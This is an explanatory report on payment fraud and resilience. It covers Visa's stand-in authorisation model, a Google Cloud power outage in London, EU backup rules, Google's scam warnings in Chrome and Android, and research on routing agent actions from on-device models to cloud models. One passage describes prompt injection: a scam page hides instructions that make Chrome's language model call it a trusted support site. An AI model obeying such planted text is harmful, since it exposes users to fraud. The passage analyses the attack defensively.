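The model may also miss a card that the owner reports stolen during the outage, if the report reaches only the bank. New kinds of fraud are another risk. A bank's analysts can write a rule against a new kind within hours, but a model that imitates the bank's past decisions has no example to copy.

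These gaps grow as an outage goes on. Digital Transactions' *Visa Leverages Artificial Intelligence for Smarter Stand-in Processing* describes the model as using each cardholder's behaviour up to the time of the outage. Eight hours into an outage, the issuer's most recent decision on any account is at least eight hours old. A simulation on ordinary days may therefore represent the first minutes of an outage better than its last hours. It also leaves out how people behave during an outage, when honest customers retry refused cards and thieves may notice that the bank is down.

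A model that imitates a bank also learns the bank's mistakes. If the bank tends to refuse honest customers when they travel, the model will learn to refuse them too, and each such refusal will count as correct because it matches the bank's decision.

A cap on what each card can spend during an outage, like the one on Swedish chips, would limit the damage from all of these errors. But the cap would have to be fairly low to help much, so it would bring back some of the refusals the model was meant to prevent.

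### When the issuer returns

Visa's paper does not cover what happens when the bank comes back online. Card networks normally store a notice of each stand-in decision, and the issuer uses these notices to update its balances. By then the customer has left with the goods, so the issuer can't undo an approval, and the account may end up overdrawn. The issuer can't correct a mistaken refusal either, because the customer has already paid another way or gone home.

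Payments may also appear twice, such as when a shop repeats a request that seemed to have failed. After an outage at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025, Monica Eaton, whose company helps merchants handle disputed payments, expected more complaints from customers who believed they had paid twice. In American Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage*, she advised businesses to look for duplicate charges before customers reported them.

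Issuers could use this clean-up to test the model. They could run each stand-in payment through their own systems, using the balance and fraud reports from the moment of purchase, and compare their decisions with the model's. This would measure how often the two match during real outages, including the hours when the model's information was out of date.

### When the primary and the backup fail together

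Visa can stand in for an issuer only if the payment request reaches Visa. In June 2026 Worldpay, which handles card payments for shops, had intermittent trouble authorising payments after a power disruption at another company. Some pubs and shops took only cash during an England World Cup match, according to *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026).

A backup is most valuable when its failures are independent of the primary's. Suppose each is down for one hour in 1,000, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for one hour in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the primary's downtime has a cause that also disables the backup, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, about 100 times as long.

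Such shared causes often come from cloud companies. The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in a group of data centres in northern Virginia. The credit union Navy Federal confirmed that the outage disrupted several of its services, and TechInformed reported problems at Lloyds and Halifax in Britain. American Banker reported that Amazon traced the connection failures to an internal system that monitors the health of its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. That system helps the cloud keep working when other parts fail.

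Exactly a year later, a power failure at a Google data centre in London showed in more detail how a backup can fail. The incident report by Google Cloud (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The site normally has two power feeds, A and B. Technicians had disconnected feed B for repairs, so feed A carried the whole load.
2. At 06:53 a cable fault outside the building cut feed A. Batteries took over, with enough charge for about five minutes, while the diesel generators were supposed to start.
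3. The generators had two controllers, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which measured feed B at a point before the open switch. Both therefore registered a healthy power supply and never started the generators.
4. Staff tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the control system blocked the attempt because of the same misleading reading.
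5. The batteries ran out, and the servers lost power at 07:00. Customers' software moved its work to two neighbouring zones, groups of Google data centres that were meant to fail independently. The rush overloaded them, and some of the moves failed for lack of capacity.

The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Ingham reports that it affected card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals and sign-ins at Revolut, a British digital bank. Revolut did not publicly name the cause, but a person familiar with the matter linked the problems to Google's failure, according to The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026). Customers in Singapore also had trouble.

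It is unclear how many Revolut card payments the networks approved in the bank's place. An issuer whose systems are only partly working may send back refusals or errors, and a network may not stand in for an issuer that has answered. The same problem occurred in September 2026, when the Danish terminals received mistaken refusals.

Smarter STIP runs on different computers from the bank's, so it can keep working when the bank's systems are down. But because it imitates the bank's decisions, it would repeat many of the bank's errors of judgement. The standby controller had a similar limitation, since it could have replaced a broken controller but had the same mistake in its logic. An organisation that wants a second opinion as well as a backup would do better with a model trained on confirmed fraud, although that model would match the bank's decisions less often.

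### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and payment companies since 17 January 2025, according to FAST LTA's *DORA* (2026). Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022), requires firms to decide which data to back up and how often, based on how critical or confidential the data are. They must also set up backup systems that they can activate, and periodically test their backup and recovery procedures.

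A firm that restores data with its own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source system. This requirement addresses the risk of both failing together, but it leaves room for interpretation. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, confirms in *DORA038* that the Act does not define "own systems" or "source ICT system".

According to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, Article 12 also requires all but the smallest firms to keep spare computing capacity, and requires firms to check and reconcile their data after any recovery. Only central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, must have a second processing site far from the first. An ordinary bank could apparently comply by using a neighbouring zone, which would have given little protection in London.

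Britain is outside the EU and has its own rules. Its Financial Conduct Authority lists Google Cloud as a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The designation dates from 13 July 2026, three months before the outage, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026).

Regular testing might not have prevented the London failure. Google had tested the generators under load on 14 October, six days earlier. Technicians disconnected feed B because of problems found in that test, and the controllers' mistake mattered only while feed B was disconnected but still live upstream. A test with both feeds in their normal position would probably have missed it. Google Cloud has since corrected the controllers' logic and suspended planned maintenance at similar sites. Staff at the London site now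 rehearse the emergency procedure, including a manual restart of the generators, twice per shift.

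## Google's on-phone and in-browser scam detection

Chip cards and Visa's stand-in model assess a payment after the customer has asked for it. In many scams, fraud is hard to spot at that point because a scammer has talked the customer into paying, and the payment comes from the customer's own phone with the right PIN. The bank may see only a transfer to a new payee. The customer's device has better evidence, such as a fake virus alert in the browser or a phone call with a stranger who is watching the screen.

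Google has built scam checks for its Chrome browser and for Android phones. In Chrome, a server determines whether to show a warning, while on Android the customer usually decides whether to follow one. None of these checks approves or refuses a payment.

### How Chrome checked pages in 2025

In a tech support scam, a web page claims that the visitor's computer has a virus, and the scammer then charges for a repair or asks for remote access to the machine. Some of these pages fill the whole screen and disable the keyboard and mouse to cause panic. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe the check that Google added in May 2025:

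1. Chrome looks for behaviour typical of such scams, such as a page locking the keyboard.
2. If it finds any, it gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's computer, and asks for signals such as the page's intent.
3. Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. It does so only for users who have opted in to a mode called Enhanced Protection.
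4. Safe Browsing combines the signals with other intelligence and data about the site. If it finds that the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning in place of the page.

Other users benefit indirectly, because Google adds the dangerous sites it discovers this way to its blocklists.

Chrome uses a lightweight trigger first because a language model is too demanding to run on every page. Google also limits how much text the model processes and how much it uses the graphics processor. But a scam page that avoids the trigger never reaches the model. Suppose the trigger fires on 70% of scam pages and the later steps catch 90% of those. Chrome then warns about 63% of scam pages, and catching every page that sets off the trigger would raise that only to 70%. If the trigger fired on 90% of scam pages and the later steps still caught 90% of those, Chrome would warn about 81%, but the model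 would also have to process more legitimate pages.

Google gives two reasons for checking web pages on the user's device. The average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so it is often gone before Google's crawlers (programs that visit and check web pages) can find it. A site can also show a harmless page to crawlers and the scam to real visitors.

Google leaves the verdict to its server, which has more information about the site. A scammer's copy of a computer maker's support page can contain the same text as the original, in which case only the web address and its history distinguish them. Deciding centrally also lets Google change its threshold for everyone at once.

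The model runs in the background to avoid interrupting browsing, so the check presumably fails open, meaning visitors can use the page until the verdict arrives. That is a sensible default when nearly all pages are harmless, but it leaves some time for a scam to succeed before the verdict.

### The move to the server in 2026

Google has since moved Chrome's Gemini check off the device. For Enhanced Protection users, it now runs on Google's servers and covers fake antivirus and browser-update scams as well as tech support scams, according to *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026). A year earlier, *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* (Torres, 2025) said Google would soon expand the on-device version to cover fake viruses and fake giveaways.

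The two reasons Google gave in 2025 still hold, but they only explain why the user's browser should capture the page. The model can process the captured text anywhere. Running it on a server lets Google use a larger model and reduces the load on the user's computer.

The new protection reduces privacy because Chrome now sends Google a page's text, whereas in 2025 it sent the model's summary of the page. In *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, Gangwar (2026) calls the new protection better but "more intrusive". Google says that Chrome sends the text only when a site shows high-confidence signs of a scam, and that Google does not log the text, keep it or train models on it. The first filter presumably still runs in the browser, since Google would otherwise need the text before deciding whether Chrome should send it.

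Google also split its warnings into two levels. "Dangerous" sites still get a full-page red warning, while "suspicious" sites, about which Google is less confident, now get a milder one (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). Google says the milder design lets it show more warnings.

Google has in effect set two thresholds and left the cases between them to the user. The user is an odd choice of reviewer, because they have less information about the site than the server has. But they may know how they got there, and a link in an unexpected text message is strong evidence of a scam. Google has not published either threshold or explained in its announcement how a site's owner could get a mistaken warning reviewed.

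### Warnings during a phone call

Android's Scam Detection uses a Gemini model on the phone to analyse calls for speech patterns common in fraud, and warns the user during the call. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the phone neither stores nor shares the conversation. The feature is off by default and never runs in calls with the user's contacts. It is available on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Germany, and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States.

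A second warning appears when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing the phone's screen and talking on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. These three conditions are enough to trigger it, so it needs no learned model. Scammers who pose as bank staff often ask victims to share their screens so that they can read account details or guide the victim through a transfer.

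9to5Google reports that the warning covers most of the screen and has a large red "End call now" button, which also stops screen sharing. The warning tells the user not to follow the caller's instructions. The user can continue only after 30 seconds, a pause that Google hopes will break the "spell" of an urgent call.

Google began testing the warning in Britain in 2025 with the banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. By December, it covered most major British banks, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. Google had also started pilots in Brazil and India, and was beginning one in the United States with apps including Cash App and JPMorganChase. In India, the supported apps include Google Pay, Paytm and Navi, according to *Android's new alert system warns users when "Banking Apps" are opened* (2025).

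Both warnings leave the final decision to the person the scammer is deceiving, for two good reasons. The customer can often distinguish a scammer from a grandson with a new number who is helping with an app, and the phone can't. A warning also delays a legitimate payment by only 30 seconds, while a refusal might make the customer lose a flat they are buying. But a reviewer should be independent of the case, and the customer isn't, because the scammer is talking to them as they decide.

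### When the phone decides for the customer

Android overrides the user when a mistaken block would do little harm. During a call with someone outside the user's contacts, it prevents the user from turning off Google's malware scanner, installing an app from outside the app store for the first time, or giving an app accessibility permissions, which can let the app control the phone. These checks run "completely on device", according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025). Android now also blocks the phone's developer settings during calls with strangers, according to Kade's *Android December Scam Protections* (2026). Hardly anyone needs to change such settings during a call, and those who do can hang up first.

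Android also ends some calls itself. Scammers can fake the number on the screen so that a call seems to come from the customer's bank. With "verified financial calls", the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. The customer must have installed the app and signed in. Some banks also list numbers they never call from, and Android immediately ends any call that appears to come from one of them. Liderman (2026), in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, named Revolut and two Brazilian banks, Itaú and Nubank, as the first to take part.

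Google's two descriptions of the rule differ on what happens if the app gets no reply from the bank. Liderman writes that the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank is not calling, so without a reply the call would continue. According to the help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, the phone ends the call if the bank "can't confirm" that it is genuine, so without a reply the call would end.

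There is a good case for failing closed here, which means ending the call when in doubt. Suppose ending a genuine call costs 5 euros in trouble, since the customer can ring the bank back, and a successful scam costs 500. Ending the call then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a scam is above 5/505, or about 1%. But 5 euros would be far too low if the bank was calling about a theft in progress.

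### What leaves the device

Google has moved some of its scam detection for text messages to the cloud, as it did in Chrome. In 2025 it promised that all message processing would stay on the phone. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced an optional mode for Google Messages in which Gemini models in the cloud assess conversations with unknown senders. Google says it encrypts these messages and processes them in a sealed environment that even its own staff can't look into. The smaller Gemini Nano model stays on the phone and checks unfamiliar links.

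| Check | Work on the device | What leaves the device | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2025 | Trigger and Gemini Nano | Signals such as the page's intent | Google's server |
| Chrome, late 2026 | Probably the first filter | Text of pages with strong scam signs | Google's server |
| Scam Detection in calls | Gemini model | No part of the conversation | Customer |
| Banking-app warning | Fixed rule | Google mentions nothing | Customer |
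| Verified financial calls | Phone asks the bank's app | Google does not specify | Bank |
| Google Messages, optional mode | Gemini Nano checks links | Encrypted messages from unknown senders | Customer |

Phone calls are the clearest case for a model that stays on the device. The audio is private, it includes another person's voice, and a warning is useful only if it arrives before the victim pays.

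### How a scammer gets past a warning

A scammer who knows about the banking-app warning can prepare the victim for it by saying, "Your phone will show an alert because of the hacker, just wait until it goes away." The warning would then seem to confirm the scammer's story. The 30-second pause helps less if the scammer keeps talking through it. Because the victim is sharing their screen, the scammer may also be able to read the warning, unless Android hides it from the shared picture.

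The scammer can also avoid the trigger. The rule applies to numbers outside the user's contacts, so the caller could ask the victim to save the number first. The caller could also have the victim stop sharing the screen, then dictate the steps of the transfer.

*New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a new option to pause Advanced Protection, Android's strictest security mode, for three hours before it turns back on automatically. A scammer might exploit the pause, which is long enough for a fraudulent transfer.

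Some safeguards work even if the victim trusts the caller. Android blanks out login fields and payment screens while the user shares the screen, and in October 2026 Google began extending this from apps to web pages. The scammer can still tell the victim what to type, but can't read the password or check the result. Scammers also use call forwarding to intercept the one-time codes that banks send. Android will block apps from turning on call forwarding in the background, but if the user dials the forwarding code, perhaps because a scammer asked them to, Android only shows a warning.

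Frequent false alarms would weaken all these warnings, since people learn to dismiss an alert that is usually wrong. Suppose one in 200 calls from unknown numbers is a scam, and a detector flags 90% of scams and 2% of honest calls. In 10,000 calls, it would flag 45 scams and 199 honest calls, so only about 18% of its warnings would be right.

If a filter first removed enough ordinary calls that one in ten of the rest was a scam, 83% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. Google says Scam Detection applies only to calls the phone has already identified as potential scams. This may be such a filter, but Google does not explain how the phone identifies those calls.

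### Misleading the model and faking the phone's signals

The scammer writes the page that Chrome's model reads, so the page could include hidden instructions to describe it as a trusted company's support site, a trick known as prompt injection. Bawa and colleagues name prompt injection as a possible exploit that Google was still researching, along with "timing bypass", which presumably means showing the scam only after the check has finished.

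Safe Browsing's other evidence limits the damage, since hidden text can't change a domain's reputation. This works less well for a site that is a few minutes old and has no reputation yet. The server could treat new sites as suspicious, but many are legitimate, and a scammer can also put the page on a hacked older site.

The device can also send false signals. Someone with a modified browser could report a competitor's legitimate page as a scam, and if Google trusted that report, its blocklists would spread the error to other users. To guard against this, the server should require matching reports from several unrelated devices before it blocks a site for everyone. Google has not described how it handles this problem.

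With scam warnings, the phone's owner normally wants the signals to be true, but in payment fraud the owner may be the fraudster. A thief who has loaded stolen card details onto a phone has a reason to fake a familiar location and normal use. A bank that relies on an on-device fraud score therefore needs some proof that the phone's software is genuine.

Liderman describes two steps towards this. Criminals have begun distributing altered versions of Android that look official but secretly compromise the phone. Android 17 includes a check, at first only on Pixel phones, that shows owners whether they have an official version. Google also publishes a permanent public list of its genuine apps, so anyone can spot a fake. Both help an honest owner more than a bank, which needs proof that the phone can send and a fraudster can't forge. A security chip in the phone can provide this proof by signing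 a statement of what software the phone is running. The bank still doesn't learn who is holding the phone or who they are talking to on it.

### What Google has measured

Google has published several large numbers about these features, but apparently no rate of missed scams or false alarms for any of them. For the banking-app warning, the only result it has published is that the British pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Google does not say how many people saw the warning, how many continued anyway, or how many of the calls were scams.

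The claims for Chrome are harder to interpret. In May 2025, Bawa and Parakh wrote in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* that Enhanced Protection kept users "twice as safe" as the standard mode. By October 2026, Google had raised the claim to ten times. Pogorelec reports that the newer figure compares the average number of warnings that users of the two modes see. False warnings in Enhanced Protection would therefore count as added safety, and the new warnings for suspicious sites could raise the figure further even if they prevented no scams.

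Google's count of more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month has a similar weakness, because it includes everything that Android blocked or flagged, including ordinary spam. In a YouGov survey that Google commissioned, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. This is a more relevant measure, but it relies on people recognising scams and doesn't measure scam calls or money lost.

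Banks could produce better evidence. They know which customers later reported a scam, so they could count how many victims had seen a warning and paid anyway. This would require the phone to notify the banking app when it shows a warning, and Google's announcements don't mention such notifications. A bank could also use them to hold a large transfer made minutes after a warning and have an employee call the customer.

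## Experiments with small language models that call a cloud model

Academic researchers, unlike Google, have published error rates for systems that combine a small language model with a larger one. The small model attempts a task, software estimates how likely the result is to be wrong, and the larger model takes over the doubtful cases. Most of these experiments use general-knowledge questions or office tasks, not payments.

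A language model outputs text rather than a probability, so developers first need a way to measure its uncertainty.

### Measuring a language model's uncertainty

The cheapest measures use numbers that the model computes anyway. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Developers can average the probabilities of the tokens it chose, or they can use perplexity, which gives improbable tokens more weight. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

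perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Lower perplexity means more confidence, and 1 divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model turns a customer's request into a payment instruction of four tokens. Three have a probability of 99%, but the payee's name has only 10%. The plain average is 77% and the geometric mean is 56%, so neither shows how uncertain the payee's name is.

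In a variant called p(True), the model judges its own answer with the word "True" or "False". The confidence score is the probability of "True" relative to that of "False".

A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, to predict whether the answer will be right. It needs training examples with known answers. It also needs access to the internal states, which an app may not have if it uses a model built into the phone.

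Software can also have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This is slow on a phone. A short hint in Oliveira's word game took one to two seconds, so five attempts in a row would take five to ten, which is too long at a checkout. Comparing the answers by counting shared words can also miss disagreement. "Approve the payment" and "decline the payment" are opposite decisions, but they share two of their four distinct words and would be rated 50% similar.

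Finally, the developer can ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the number it gives is also generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

### Eight methods compared

Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, compared eight versions of these measures for routing questions from a small model to a large one. They used eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two larger models (Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini) and 14 public datasets, in more than 1,500 combinations. They ran the experiments on data-centre processors, not phones.

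The researchers compared the methods by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Three methods consistently did best: a probe trained on the same kind of question, a probe trained only on the other 13 datasets, and perplexity. Stated confidence did poorly whether the model gave it with the answer or in reply to a follow-up question. The p(True) method was erratic. With one Microsoft model, it worked well on arithmetic problems but failed on common-sense questions.

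Small models came close to large ones on the questions where they were most confident. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, a model with 4 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where the smaller model was most confident. A phone that answered only those questions itself would lose little accuracy but would send the other 80% to the cloud.

Chuang and colleagues also found that the spread of confidence scores depended mainly on the model and the method, and very little on the dataset. Thresholds chosen on 13 datasets therefore worked about as well on the remaining one as thresholds chosen on that dataset itself. This would help a bank that has no labelled cases when it launches a service. But it also raises a concern about calibration, because if a model's average confidence is the same on easy and hard tasks, it can't match the model's accuracy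 on both.

Developers can also train a model to judge when to escalate. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that rewards the on-device model for correct answers and penalises it for each escalation. The model learns to attempt a problem first and then decide whether it needs help. They report that this routes requests more accurately than a separate classifier given only the request, although the device has to run the first attempt.

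### How STEPGATE routes each action

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) applies these ideas to agents, programs that carry out tasks using tools such as a calendar or an email account. Its system, STEPGATE, decides before each action whether the small model's proposal is good enough. A single request can contain both easy and hard steps. For example, an agent asked to "pay the electricity bill" might search for the bill, choose between two payees with similar names, and then send the money.

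STEPGATE collects six kinds of signal about each proposed action:

- Token probabilities: how uncertain the model was about the tool's name and the details it filled in.
- Tool margin: how far the chosen tool was ahead of the next most likely one.
- Format: whether the required fields are present and contain the right kind of value.
- Agreement: whether repeated proposals name the same tool and details.
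- History: earlier errors, repeated actions and ambiguous results.
- Risk: whether the action only reads data, changes something, or is hard to undo.

A small classifier, which Younesi calls the gate, combines the signals into a probability that the action will fail. It learns from the small model's past successes and failures. STEPGATE then compares that probability with two thresholds:

1. At or below the lower threshold, the device carries out the action.
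2. Between the thresholds, the device checks locally. It can generate a few more proposals, see whether they agree, and revise the action once.
3. At or above the upper threshold, the cloud model proposes the action instead, and the software checks that proposal too.

If neither model produces an acceptable action, the agent stops or asks the user. To save time, STEPGATE starts with the signals that are quick to compute and generates extra proposals only for doubtful cases.

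The thresholds are lower for riskier actions, much as Chow's rule would require when mistakes do more harm. Suppose they are 15% and 40% for a search, and 5% and 20% for a payment. With a 10% chance of failure, the device would run the search immediately but check the payment locally. At 25%, it would check the search locally and send the payment to the cloud.

Younesi sorts actions into four risk tiers, R0 to R3. Searching a calendar is R0, saving a draft email is R1, emailing someone outside the organisation is R2, and permanently deleting a file is R3. The tier depends on the details of the action as well as the tool, so a bulk deletion ranks higher than a narrow one. R2 includes actions with financial consequences, so a payment would be at least R2. A transfer that the bank can't recall would presumably be R3.

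Every action must satisfy separate fixed rules, such as lists of permitted tools, rate limits and a requirement for human confirmation, even when the gate predicts a low chance of failure. This matters for payments because the gate predicts whether the agent has filled in the instruction correctly, not whether the customer should be sending the money.

### Limiting what goes to the cloud

When STEPGATE escalates an action, it doesn't send the agent's whole history. The cloud model receives:

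- the current part of the user's goal;
- the relevant tools and their formats;
- a short summary of the situation;
- the small model's proposed action;
- the uncertainty and risk information;
- the earlier results needed for this decision.

Younesi recommends removing sensitive values or replacing them with placeholders when the cloud model doesn't need them. In a test of single actions, STEPGATE exchanged an average of 134.5 tokens per task with the larger model, compared with 475 when the larger model did everything. Most of that saving came from escalating only 30.8% of the actions, which at 475 tokens each would alone bring the average down to 146. Trimming what is sent could save much more in a long task, which has more history to leave out.

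The number of tokens is also a poor measure of privacy, as Younesi notes. An account number takes few tokens but reveals more than a page of tool descriptions. *CoSense-LLM* (2025) describes a router that weighs privacy loss along with delay, energy use and cloud fees. It estimates privacy loss from how much raw data would leave the device. The router can answer locally, look up relevant documents and then answer locally, or send a compact prompt to the cloud.

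In fraud detection, trimming the data sent to the cloud can remove the evidence that makes escalation worthwhile. If the phone replaces the payee's account number with "account A", the cloud model can't check whether other customers have reported that account. A bank could send the number and leave out the customer's messages and location. The phone should send the fields that the cloud can compare with data the phone lacks.

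### The 100-task test

Younesi tested STEPGATE on 100 tasks involving calendars, email, files and search, in a simulated environment with scripted results. Tasks took 4.1 actions on average and eight at most. Both models were from the Qwen2.5 family. The local model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits, stood in for the cloud model. That is far smaller than the models cloud companies now offer, so a real cloud model might help more.

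| Method | Tasks completed | Actions sent to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 0% |
| One routing choice per request | 57% | 30% |
| Random escalation | 60% | 30% |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 66% | 38% |
| STEPGATE | 69% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 100% |

The router that decided once per request whether to escalate did so before the agent had received any results. It couldn't adjust when a search returned two meetings with the same name, and it did no better than random escalation.

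STEPGATE completed 21 more tasks than the small model alone (95% confidence interval 11 to 31 percentage points). Random escalation completed 12 more than the small model, so more than half of STEPGATE's gain came from using the larger model for 30% of actions, regardless of which ones. The other 9 points are the estimated benefit of choosing which actions to escalate, but chance could explain them (confidence interval −0.6 to 18.8, p = 0.108). If the true benefit is 9 points, a test would need roughly 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

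The single-action test had only 52 tasks, but it shows more about the signals. The gate had an AUC of 0.829 with all its signals, but only 0.565, barely better than chance, with token probabilities alone. Perplexity, which is also based on token probabilities, did much better in the benchmark by Chuang and colleagues, perhaps because answering a question differs from filling in a form. One wrong detail can ruin an action while the average token probability stays high, as in the example with the doubtful payee.

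STEPGATE carried out 2 wrong actions in tiers R2 and R3, compared with 8 for the small model alone. The evidence that its risk signals caused this improvement is weak. When Younesi removed them and kept the escalation rate the same, the agent completed just as many tasks and made one more risky mistake. Stricter thresholds for payments are still sensible, but this experiment doesn't show how much they help.

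### When the local model is almost as good

Routing can only fix errors that the larger model would avoid. The larger model succeeded on 92.3% of the 52 tasks, and a local model with 3 billion parameters succeeded on 88.5% by itself, a gap of two tasks. With a target of escalating half the actions, learned routing like STEPGATE's raised the local model's success rate to 90.4%, while random escalation raised it to 90.8%.

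The 3-billion-parameter model alone also beat the 1.5-billion-parameter model with STEPGATE, which scored 82.7%. The larger model sent nothing to the cloud, but it used roughly 6 gigabytes of memory instead of 3 and took 1.15 seconds per action, while STEPGATE averaged 0.78 seconds. For an organisation whose customers have recent phones, a better local model may be a better investment than a router.

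This argument is weaker for fraud, because a bank's servers have information that the phone lacks, whereas both models in these tests worked from the same information.

Younesi found that the larger model corrected some types of error much more often than others, so a likely local failure isn't always a good reason to escalate. Moslem and Kelleher describe RouteLMT, a translation router that instead estimates how much the larger model would improve on the smaller one. For a payment, such a router would send the case to the cloud when the server probably has relevant information, and otherwise go straight to the customer or a reviewer.

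### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Younesi chose STEPGATE's thresholds on validation data, with no guarantee about new cases. Conformal methods provide a guarantee by using cases held out from training to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a chosen bound.

Suppose a banking app uses a small language model to judge whether a message asking for money is a scam. The bank wants the phone to misjudge at most 5% of all messages, and it escalates those below a minimum confidence. It tests several thresholds on 499 held-out messages:

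| Minimum confidence | Settled on the phone | Settled wrongly | (Wrong + 1) / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 210 | 6 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 320 | 15 | 3.2% |
| 70% | 390 | 24 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 440 | 37 | 7.6% |

The rule is to pick the lowest threshold for which (errors + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the bound, where n is the number of held-out cases. Here the threshold is 70%, and the phone handles 78% of the messages itself.

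The extra 1 counts the next message as an error in advance. If the next message and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next message is equally likely to be any of the 500, so its chance of being an error is at most about 25 in 500. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad model has to escalate more messages.

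The guarantee limits errors to 5% of all messages, while the error rate among those the phone settles is 24/390, or 6.2%. It is also an average, so if only 4% of messages were scams, the model could pass every one of them as genuine and still meet the bound. A bank would do better to apply the rule to confirmed scams alone, so that it limits the share of scams missed. Even with no errors in n held-out cases, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), so a bound of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

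*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to choose which models should answer a question. Its router selects a group from seven language models, or abstains if none seems suitable, and the rule limits how often its choice excludes every correct option. The selected models then vote. Across four general benchmarks, the best version averaged 62.1% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. The guarantee covers the choice of group but not the vote, so the final answer can still be wrong. Running several models for each question suits a server better than a phone.

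*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the phone-to-cloud case. Its three models answer in order of cost, and each passes on the questions where its confidence is too low. The method divides the permitted error rate among the three stages and checks each stage on separate data. If any stage fails its check, a fallback chosen in advance replaces the whole cascade.

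Useful guarantees were hard to obtain in these experiments. The main comparison allowed errors on up to 45% of questions. Actual error rates were 17% to 35%, but the cascade failed its check on every benchmark when the limit was 25%. The middle model alone was also more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks. The guarantee doesn't count errors in fallback answers, so a bank that used the same definition could meet its target by sending every case to reviewers, no matter how often the reviewers were wrong.

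These guarantees don't extend easily to STEPGATE. Each action depends on earlier actions and on which model chose them, so the actions in a task aren't exchangeable. Younesi suggests treating a whole task as one case, which would require many more tasks for calibration.

### When fraudsters change their behaviour

Fraudsters also deliberately break the assumption of exchangeability. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives fraud detection as a clear example of data that change in a "nearly adversarial way".

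In the scam-message example, suppose 100 of the 499 held-out messages were scams and the phone wrongly passed 12 of them. The other 12 errors were genuine messages it flagged as scams. Fraudsters then find a wording that makes the model pass 60 of every 100 scams with high confidence. In a similar batch, the phone would make 72 errors, a rate of 14%, although the threshold and the original calculation haven't changed. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks. If attackers can shift the model's scores far enough, the guarantee can fail completely.

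An on-device model makes it easier for a fraudster to find wording that passes, because they can install the app and keep trying. The bank may never see the failed attempts, whereas a server would have a record of them.

A conformal method produces a set of possible answers that should usually include the right one. When the data change, it is hard to predict how much less reliable these sets will become. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rate at which the sets included the right answer fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected changed data in all eight tasks but gave little indication of which ones would have large drops.

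Recalibrating on recent cases helps, but a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later. Random checks, like those that EMV terminals make, would give an earlier warning. If the phone sent a random 2% of its confident decisions to the cloud model to check, the bank could see disagreements rising before the complaints arrived. However, some private data would then leave the phone even when the on-device model was confident.

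### The nearest test on financial tasks

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to route financial tasks between a device and the cloud. The closest, *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), routed financial, legal and customer-service tasks among four models on servers. The smallest model, DistilBERT, has 66 million parameters and could fit on a phone. The largest, GPT-4 Turbo, cost about 800 times as much to use.

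Routing worked best on narrow tasks. It cut the cost of finding names and other standard items in American company filings by 82%, while accuracy (scored on both missed and false items) fell only from 94.2 to 93.8. It cut the cost of summarising filings by 47%, but human experts judged 24% of the summaries worse than the largest model's.

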